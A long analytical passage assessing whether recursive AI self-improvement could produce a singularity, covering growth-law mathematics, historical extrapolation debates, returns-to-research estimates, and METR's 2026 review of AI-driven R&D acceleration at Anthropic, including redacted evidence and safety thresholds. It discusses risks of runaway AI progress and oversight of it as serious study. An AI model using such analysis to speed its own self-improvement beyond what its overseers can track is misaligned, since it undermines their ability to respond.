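The ceiling may be far below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord lists several lower limits, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of computing power, and a lack of training data. Growth could also stall because of the system's own size or complexity, as Allen, Greaves and Chollet expected. His last phase is therefore consistent with the critics' claim that all growth levels off.

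The third phase is exponential only because Ord assumes that each cycle improves capability by the same percentage. If the percentage rises, growth can keep accelerating after generation time has reached its floor. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows this by adding a delay to the model in which AI supplies the research labour. Each improvement affects the amount of research only after developers have deployed it, so this month's research might depend on the AI of three months ago.

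Any fixed delay provably removes the singularity, however strong the feedback. If the delay is three months, the researchers available over the next three months depend on AI levels that are already settled and finite, so the AI level, A, can grow by only a finite amount in that time. The same is true of every later three-month period, so A remains finite at every date.

The growth that remains is double-exponential if the returns ratio is above 1. With a delay of three months and a ratio of 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A could go from a thousand to a million in one such period, and to a trillion in the next. With a one-year delay, each period would last about 25 months. Li and colleagues use these values only as an illustration, but growth can still be faster than exponential despite a delay.

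### Dangerous speeds without a singularity

Ord warns against treating the theorem as reassurance. If people working without AI would have taken capability along some path A(t), AI might speed this up to A(10t). Each year would then bring a decade of progress, even though the curve would keep its shape, with no singularity and, if A(t) was exponential, no acceleration after the initial jump.

Safety researchers, company boards and governments would then have a tenth as long to respond to each advance, unless AI sped up their work as well. A company three months behind the leader would be behind by what used to be two and a half years of progress. Ord worries that this could produce a winner-takes-all contest. Solomonoff had a similar concern in 1985, when he asked readers to imagine a century of science and technology, from relativity and aeroplanes to nuclear weapons and large computers,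 arriving in a single year.

If the gain from each cycle stays the same, a tenfold speed-up requires cycles a tenth as long as today's, so a high enough minimum cycle time would prevent it. Showing that AI development cycles can never be shorter than half their present length would therefore be a much stronger objection than showing only that they can't reach zero. A critic would still have to explain why AI couldn't make each cycle more productive.

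### One loop and one measure

The theorem describes a single loop, in which each cycle begins after the previous one finishes. Real AI development has many loops running at once, and their durations don't combine simply. If engineers could double a model's usefulness within days by improving its scaffold, but then had to wait three months for a new model before improving the scaffold again, progress would depend mainly on the three-month loop. If they could keep improving the scaffold without new models, that wait would no longer limit progress. Li and colleagues' proof has the same weakness, because it doesn't cover a system with a second, immediate feedback channel.

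In another of their models, AI does all the research, but developers divert a growing share of its labour to other uses, such as safety work or oversight. With the same returns ratio, the singularity becomes exponential growth if the diverted share reaches 47 per cent by the time capability has risen tenfold and 85 per cent by the time it has risen a thousandfold. Diverting a constant share only postpones the singularity. A strict singularity therefore requires developers to keep putting enough of the extra labour back into AI research, even as that labour becomes extremely valuable elsewhere.

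The other simplification is to describe AI with a single number. The theorem applies to any quantity that meets its two conditions, but an AI that becomes infinite on one measure need not have unlimited ability in general. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at work that has no clear way to check the answers.

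## Whether past growth can show a singularity coming

Before a feedback loop runs away, the data should show growth that keeps speeding up. People have looked for this pattern in world population, economic output and the performance of AI systems. The most famous attempt dated the singularity to Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed, as UA.News reported in *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026).

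### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot contrasted people with fruit flies. Flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off along an S-curve. People can communicate and cooperate, and a large, well-connected population might act like a single player in a game against nature. If so, a larger population could grow at a higher percentage rate.

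They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. In the best fit, the growth rate rose almost exactly in proportion to the population. This is the growth law with p = 2, which Kremer later derived from a theory of invention. It gives the following equation, where N is the number of people and t is the year:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day meant little. Here is how the equation compares with the actual population:

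| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% too low |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 11% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | more than three times too high |

This was a good forecast for forty years. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), it was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and the population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, but the two curves were so close by then that the disagreement hardly matters.

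The growth rate departed from the equation much earlier than the total did. Between 1960 and 1980, the population grew by about 1.9 per cent a year, slightly faster than the equation's 1.8. In the 1980s the equation required 2.4 per cent, but actual growth was only 1.8. The acceleration had therefore stopped at least a decade before the total fell below the curve, and until then the total alone still seemed to support the theory.

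Von Foerster and his colleagues supported their prediction by calculating that Charlemagne, using the same method, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also pointed out that they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. But that is 4 per cent of the years since the birth of Christ, and they were extrapolating the population from fewer than three billion to infinity. The shrinking errors show only that the estimated date was converging, which could happen whether or not population kept following the curve.

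Von Foerster and colleagues did not expect an infinite population. Their article's subtitle includes the condition "if it grows as it has grown", and the article was meant to stir up the debate about population control. They agreed with optimists that technology would always feed everyone, and concluded that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They wanted governments to halve the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) reports that von Foerster soon acknowledged in *Time* magazine that people would not literally fill the universe.

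The world's birth rate has fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, a change that von Foerster and his colleagues had called for. It fell largely because people moved to cities, received more education and chose to have smaller families. Von Foerster and his colleagues had mocked optimists for hoping that something would somehow stop the growth, but the optimists turned out to be mostly right.

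### Why the curves look alike

On a hyperbola with p = 2, the percentage growth rate is 100 divided by the number of years left until the singularity. A quantity 100 years from its singularity grows at 1.0 per cent a year, and ten years later at only 1.1 per cent. If growth also varies randomly by about one percentage point from year to year, a ten-year average is uncertain by about 0.3 points, three times the change a forecaster is trying to detect.

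Comparing levels instead of growth rates doesn't help much. In those ten years the hyperbola rises by 11.1 per cent, and an exponential with the same initial growth rate rises by 10.5 per cent. The gap between them takes 32 years to reach 7 per cent, which was the typical error in von Foerster's fit.

Clear evidence comes late, because the growth rate reaches only 5 per cent when 20 years are left before the singularity, and 10 per cent when 10 years are left. A forecaster who waits for proof will have little time to act on it, but acting earlier will often mean reacting to noise.

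### Ten thousand years of doubtful data

A longer record should help, because curves that agree over decades can differ widely over millennia. In hyperbolic growth, the time a quantity takes to double is proportional to the time left before the singularity, so a graph of doubling times is a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) plotted the doubling times of the world economy and found an almost perfectly straight line that would reach zero in the early twenty-first century.

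Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the data behind such graphs and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. Growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he argues that this could have been a single transition from slow to fast growth, with no steady acceleration before it.

Garfinkel's main complaint is that the early figures are close to guesswork. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Garfinkel also fitted a growth law to the population data up to 1700, leaving out the period when everyone agrees growth was fast. In the notation used here, the exponent p was between about 0.8 and 1.5, a range that includes exponential growth (p = 1) but not Kremer's value of 2. He gives the result little weight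 because even a careful regression is unreliable when the data are bad.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, showed how much the evidence that population growth sped up depends on the population estimate for the year 0. Suppose that population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have multiplied 13,000 times over the previous 10,000 years, which is too much to be credible, so growth must have sped up. But the population in the year 0 is very uncertain. If it only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise over the previous 10,000 years, which is believable without any acceleration.

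Christiano accepted that the data for this period are unreliable, but he still preferred a model of continuous acceleration. The main alternative joins three exponentials, for foraging, farming and industry, and has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel replied that these three kinds of economy differ so much, for instance in their energy sources and their ability to accumulate capital, that he would be surprised if one simple equation described them all.

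Roodman, whose own model reaches infinity in the 2040s, pointed out in the same discussion that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether p is 2, while any value above 1 leads to a singularity. He estimates p at about 1.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. So even if Kremer's exponent of 2 is wrong, growth could still be hyperbolic.

He also argues that any curve, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, fits any data if the forecaster may call the differences random error. A proper test must also check whether the errors look random. If someone fits an S-curve that is flat after 1950, and the population keeps rising, every later error will be in the same direction, which is a sign that the curve is wrong. Roodman's own model did only moderately well on a test of this kind. When he fitted it to output up to 1700, it gave only about a 10 per cent chance of output as high as that of 1820. He takes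 this as a sign that growth may speed up in episodes.

Garfinkel is right that the record does not establish that growth followed a smooth hyperbola. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the idea of accelerating growth, calls the fit reasonable but ambiguous. An episodic history isn't very reassuring either, because if growth has jumped twice, with farming and then with industry, it could jump again. Garfinkel thinks that someone who knew only about those jumps should put the chance of another above 50 per cent.

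### Nordhaus's tests

Economists can also look for more specific signs in recent data. Nordhaus (2017) built a model to identify them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*. In the model, the economy produces goods with labour and rapidly improving "information capital", such as computers and software. The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can substitute between labour and information capital.

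If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck. Computers keep getting better, but they matter less and less to total output, and growth slows. If it is above 1, producers switch to information capital. That capital produces more output, some of which pays for more information capital, and the growth rate rises without limit. In one simulation, Nordhaus kept the workforce constant, improved information capital by 10 per cent a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth shot up after about 70 years. (Even then, output is finite at every date, so this is a singularity only in the loose sense. Nordhaus puts the threshold at economic growth of 20 per cent a year.)

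He looked for six signs in American data:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
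| Information capital becoming a larger share of all capital | Rising | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains from computers appearing as productivity growth in other industries | No broad sign up to 2014 | Negative |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

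This was a fair conclusion about the economy of 2014, and slow productivity growth is good evidence that no takeoff had begun. The dates are much less reliable because they assume that the shares rise in a straight line. In his own model, capital's share rises faster as capital accumulates, so a straight line would put the date too late.

The elasticity may also change, as Nordhaus illustrates with the example of aircraft pilots. Labour productivity doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none. Data from a period when computers helped workers therefore provide little evidence about a period when computers replace them.

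### What a stretch of the curve leaves open

Ord makes this point more generally. Growth reaches infinity only if the time needed for all the remaining growth adds up to a finite total. That total depends on the whole growth law, including how it behaves at levels nobody has reached. Without strong assumptions about the law, measurements over a limited range cannot confirm a singularity or rule one out.

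Two made-up growth laws show why past growth is an unreliable guide to whether a singularity is coming. Suppose that A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A until it reaches 1,000, then at a rate of A²/1,000. Growth is exponential for about 6.9 units of time, and A becomes infinite one unit later. Now suppose instead that A grows at a rate of A² until it reaches 1,000, then at a rate of 1,000A. It follows a hyperbola while it rises a thousandfold, then grows exponentially forever. In both cases, no measurement taken before A reaches 1,000 could reveal the change. The law of world population growth changed as in the second case when birth rates fell, and AI could change the law of technological progress as in the first.

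Ord thinks measurements can still help. He suggests estimating the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when A rises by 1 per cent. In the simple growth law this figure is p, and a figure above 1 is limited evidence for a singularity. When A is about 22,000, the growth laws A^1.1 and A log A (with a natural logarithm) both give 1.1, but only A^1.1 leads to a singularity. To tell them apart, an observer would have to detect the figure for A log A falling to 1.05 as A rose another 22,000-fold, and measurements of AI capability are far too rough for that.

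Forecasters can learn more from evidence about the mechanism. Ord recommends tracking how long each improvement cycle takes, and suggests that governments could require AI companies to report it. If cycles stop getting shorter, a strict singularity becomes very unlikely, whatever the capability curve looks like.

### Infinity on one scale, 100 per cent on another

All of this assumes that forecasters know what to measure. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so when chess programs' ratings rise steadily, their odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. That means p is 0 if progress is measured in ratings and 1 if it is measured in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

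If a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does too, so a strict singularity remains on a logarithmic scale. But nothing can go to infinity on a scale with a maximum. This matters for METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress.

The horizon is the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time, and Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs before it fails. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, and that engineers reduce this chance by 2 percentage points a year:

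| Year | Chance of failure in each hour | Task length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.6 hours |
| 1 | 8% | 8.3 hours |
| 2 | 6% | 11.2 hours |
| 3 | 4% | 17.0 hours |
| 4 | 2% | 34.3 hours |
| 5 | 0% | infinite |

The horizon accelerates to a singularity in year 5, although reliability improved at a constant pace until it reached 100 per cent. Similarly, Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations contained an infinity at a black hole's event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates.

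An infinite time horizon would mean only that the agent never failed at the kinds of task in METR's tests. The present tests could not detect such a horizon, because their longest tasks take people about 16 hours. Ord points out that an agent with an infinite horizon might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. An infinite horizon also might not shorten the improvement cycle, because the horizon measures how long an agent can keep working, not how fast it works. An upward bend in the horizon is therefore weak evidence of an intelligence explosion.

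The choice of scale can also mislead critics. Scores on a test marked from 0 to 100 per cent have to level off, however fast the systems taking it improve, so an S-curve in those scores may come from the test's upper limit. If an agent's chance of getting through an hour without a fatal mistake rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, a graph of that percentage looks flat, but the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 hours to 693.

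### What it means to continue in the same way

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that no amount of past experience proves that the future will resemble the past. Saying that this assumption has worked so far doesn't justify it, because that argument already relies on the assumption. Hume's problem applies to every prediction, even that bread will be nourishing tomorrow, so it gives no special reason to doubt a singularity. It applies equally to a critic's prediction that growth will level off because it always has before.

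Nelson Goodman's twentieth-century problem is more useful here. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. So even if the future resembles the past, we still have to decide in what respect.

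Von Foerster's condition, that population should grow "as it has grown", is ambiguous in this way. It could mean that the growth rate would keep rising as before, which gives 26.6 billion people in 2020, or that the rate would stay at the equation's value for 1960, about 1.5 per cent a year, which gives 6.8 billion. The actual figure was 7.8 billion. Both forecasts extrapolate from the past, and the data up to 1960 could not show whether the growth rate would keep rising or stay constant.

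Goodman's answer was to trust descriptions that people have used successfully in other predictions. That rules out "grue", but it doesn't settle the argument about the singularity, because people have made successful predictions using exponentials, hyperbolas and S-curves.

### When extrapolation is still reasonable

Neither a record of acceleration nor decades of steady growth can establish whether a singularity is coming. Modis's forecast that growth will slow extends a curve beyond the data, just as von Foerster's did, and it needs the same kind of support.

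Extrapolation still works well for many questions. In 1960, von Foerster's equation would have predicted the world population of 1990 with an error of only 5 per cent. It failed when people used it to predict a population much larger than any on record, long after the conditions behind it had changed. Similarly, the trend in METR's time horizons is a reasonable guide to what AI agents will be able to do in the next year or two, but a poor guide to whether progress will eventually run away.

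How far ahead a forecaster can look depends partly on how well the method has predicted past data it was not fitted to, which is how Farmer and Lafond tested their forecasts of technology costs. It also depends on knowing what drives the trend and checking that it still does. Population forecasters needed to watch the birth rate, which had begun to fall long before the total dropped below the curve. AI forecasters need to watch how much of the research AI systems do and how much more work each further improvement takes.

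## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI labour grows

If AI does the research, growth can keep accelerating only if better AI adds to the research workforce faster than research gets harder, meaning that the returns ratio, r, is above 1. Most people in this debate accept that research gets harder but disagree about how fast.

### The price of Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence. It compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms, and found that effort was rising substantially while output per researcher was falling sharply. Keeping up the doubling of chip density known as Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

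Thorstad used the 18-fold rise in researchers between 1971 and 2014 against Bostrom's case for a runaway, but the rise has to be compared with the progress it produced. Progress that doubles every two years grows by about 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously, while the number of researchers grew by about 6.7 per cent a year. In Jones's model, when progress is steady, the returns ratio is the growth rate of progress divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers, or about 5.

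In other words, each doubling of chip density needed about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. If the researchers had been programs whose speed rose in line with chip density, each doubling would have supplied 100 per cent more. (The chips would still have needed factories, so this doesn't mean that Moore's law could have run away.)

The same rise in effort would give a much lower r in a slower-growing field. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year. If the research behind it had grown by 6.7 per cent a year, r, the ratio of the two growth rates, would be 0.3. Research productivity can therefore fall whether r is above or below 1.

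Alexey Guzey objects that Bloom and colleagues have no consistent definition of an idea. For Moore's law, they treat steady growth of 35 per cent a year as a steady output of ideas. If they had instead counted the transistors added to each chip, output per researcher would have risen sharply. This is a fair criticism of the claim that ideas everywhere are getting harder to find, but it matters less here because the returns ratio is also about percentage improvements.

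A different objection, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, is that researchers still produce valuable innovations at historical rates but markets have become worse at turning them into productivity. If so, economic statistics exaggerate how much harder research has become. However, Clancy reviews the evidence in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* and finds considerable agreement about the data themselves. On at least one measure, constant research effort doesn't keep progress constant.

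### Estimates for AI software

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that if AI automates AI research, the resulting feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Based on data from the research group Epoch AI, r is about 1.4 for image recognition but a little under 1 for the chess program Stockfish.

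In later work with Tom Houlden, Davidson put r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. He adjusted the image-recognition figure upwards because better algorithms also make AI more capable, and downwards because computing power for experiments would not grow as fast as AI labour. If the probability is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, r has a 58 per cent chance of being above 1.

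Here is what the range means, assuming that computing power is fixed, AI does all the research, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, and researchers never duplicate each other's work.

| Returns ratio r | Second doubling | First five doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 years | 98 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 years | 4.0 years | 9.2 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 years | 2.3 years | 2.5 years |

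Progress nearly stops at the bottom of the range, while at the top software becomes 32 times more efficient in just over two years. The estimates are therefore too uncertain to settle the argument, but they do show that runaway progress doesn't require an implausible value.

The estimates also can't easily separate how much progress came from more AI researchers and how much from more computing power, because the two grew together. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. If computing power drove much of the progress, multiplying the researchers alone will achieve less than the estimates imply.

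### If experiments need more computers

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this problem in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Like Nordhaus, they estimated an elasticity of substitution, but theirs was between research labour and computing power. Computing power becomes the bottleneck if this elasticity is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. The first counts all the computing power used for research. As the price of computing power fell, companies bought so much more of it per researcher that it looks like a substitute for labour.

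The second version counts how many experiments a company could run near the scale of the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing got cheaper. Companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that researchers need them. In this version, labour and computing power are complements, and a shortage of computing power could block the self-improvement loop.

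Which version is right depends on whether discoveries made with small models carry over to large ones. If they do, AI researchers can test many ideas with little compute; otherwise, every important idea needs a trial that uses a lot of it. Data from four companies over a decade provide little evidence on this question, and the decade ended before AI was doing much of the research.

The difference matters enormously. Suppose that labour and computing power start out equally important and computing power for experiments stays fixed. This is how much faster software would improve with extra labour, before ideas get any harder to find:

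| Research labour multiplied by | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on the blog Noahpinion, expects an automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop. If such AI replaced every researcher one for one, software progress would be about 16 times faster with an elasticity of 2, but just under twice as fast with an elasticity of 0.5.

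### What AI does inside the companies

In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic said in September that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The futurist Ramez Naam points out that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of the tasks on Anthropic's graph but completes none autonomously.

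OpenAI's figures are more useful because they show how often AI succeeds. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human intervention only 86 per cent of the time. Naam calculates that over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they could complete four times out of five were those that would take a person about 15 minutes. The figure for July alone was similar. On METR's benchmark, the equivalent figure for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, was about three hours.

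Naam concludes that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously eventually, but thinks diminishing returns will prevent an intelligence explosion unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

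If the strength of the loop is proportional to r, Naam's estimate puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, below Davidson's range. Part of the gap may arise because Naam starts from the performance of current systems, whereas Davidson's ratio applies to research that AI does entirely. When people do most of the work, a 1 per cent improvement in AI adds much less than 1 per cent to the research labour. The loop would therefore get stronger as AI took over more tasks, even if r never changed.

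In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* added new data from OpenAI and the first comparable figures from Google. The task length at which models succeeded 80 per cent of the time was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown far more slowly since June than forecasts had implied.

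Some of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for this would still leave benchmark results too high by a factor of three or four. Researchers may also be giving AI harder problems as it improves, which would hide progress in the companies' data.

Patel is more hopeful because AI went from unreliable addition to solving famous open problems in mathematics within about three years. He thinks AI research is similar, since it also rewards persistence and lets AI check its answers. That is true of making code run faster, but less true of the parts of AI research that are slow to test.

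Naam's data are good evidence that AI can't yet run the loop alone, but weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up human researchers. An assistant that reliably finishes 15-minute jobs could save a researcher hours every day, even if it could never complete a project on its own.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important evidence for acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, from August to October. They had access to test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal forecasts. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

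METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

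Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic had been behind its rivals, and catching up is easier than leading. METR acknowledges that the company's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make its later growth look more impressive.

Unreleased models strengthen the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks a single jump when Mythos appeared could explain the data from public models alone, but that the internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't test the internal models.

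### Was AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not responsible. This addresses Todd's suspicion, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos might have owed its scores to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think they explain why it has lasted.

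The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. Noahpinion reports that they found AI progress has accelerated while each unit of progress has become more expensive. They also estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. According to Naam's summary, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

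The two results conflict less than they seem to, because METR ruled out only one input, training compute, while Garicano and Imas include spending more broadly. A company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data, which might explain part of what METR attributes to AI. And a rising price per unit of progress doesn't rule out a runaway, as Moore's law shows.

A good new method can also speed up AI progress without starting a self-improvement loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

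METR's case that AI is the cause is therefore what matters, but the public can't see most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

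Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. They have a point, although METR did publicly disagree with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

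That number matters because Anthropic has a safety threshold at about twice the normal pace of progress. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has an incentive to overstate its pace because it is about to sell shares to the public, and an incentive to understate it because it has promised to take expensive precautions if it crosses the threshold.

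### How much labour a doubling implies

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra first separates software from hardware. Suppose that better software and more training compute used to contribute equally to progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to double in speed. She allows for a range of two to three times.

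For experiments, she assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter equally and can partly replace each other, as in the middle column of the elasticity table. Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.

Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the extra labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the figure is around ten, though she says it could be substantially more or less. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave a similar estimate, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

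The match is less impressive than it sounds because such reports can be unreliable, as METR's own experiments show. In early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers take 19 per cent longer on tasks. In a follow-up with late-2025 tools, METR (2026) estimated that the original programmers took 18 per cent less time and newly recruited ones 4 per cent less, but neither estimate clearly differed from zero. The true gain may well be larger, because the tasks and programmers that AI helps most tended to drop out of the experiment.

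Survey results also depend on what the question asks. In a METR (2026) survey about AI use, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR (2026) treated an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff as at most weak evidence of the level of risk, because of problems including its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, applied several standard economic models to this increase. All of them implied that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if each line of code was as useful as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

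In Cotra's model, doubling research labour makes software improve about 1.4 times as fast and makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. That is well below METR's central estimate. But Kwa's figure is a minimum and predates the models that Anthropic's staff were using in October, so it doesn't refute METR's estimate.

METR's estimate is some evidence against a severe computing bottleneck. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the speed of software progress, which on Cotra's equal split would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. A true doubling of overall speed would therefore rule out an elasticity of 0.5 unless computing power for experiments had also sped up, but METR's lower figure of 1.3 would be compatible with it.

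But a doubling doesn't show that r is above 1. In an earlier example with a ratio of 0.67, handing research from people to AI tripled the growth rate without causing runaway growth. The same could be happening at Anthropic. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, and thinks there is a substantial risk of further acceleration. It isn't confident about this, because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

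### The forecasts that moved

METR's report changed some forecasts a great deal. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had changed theirs only slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at 50 per cent. The term means roughly an AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over the best human researchers working without AI. Eli Lifland's median date was around 2030.

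Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They took METR's figures to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly the result of attributing 80 per cent of a doubling in pace to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). If the true acceleration were a factor of 1.3, the same share would give only 1.23, so their revision depends heavily on a central estimate that outsiders can't check.

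Others also changed their forecasts. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a deadly disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. But the magazine adds that even most people who worry about such risks still expect them to be years away.

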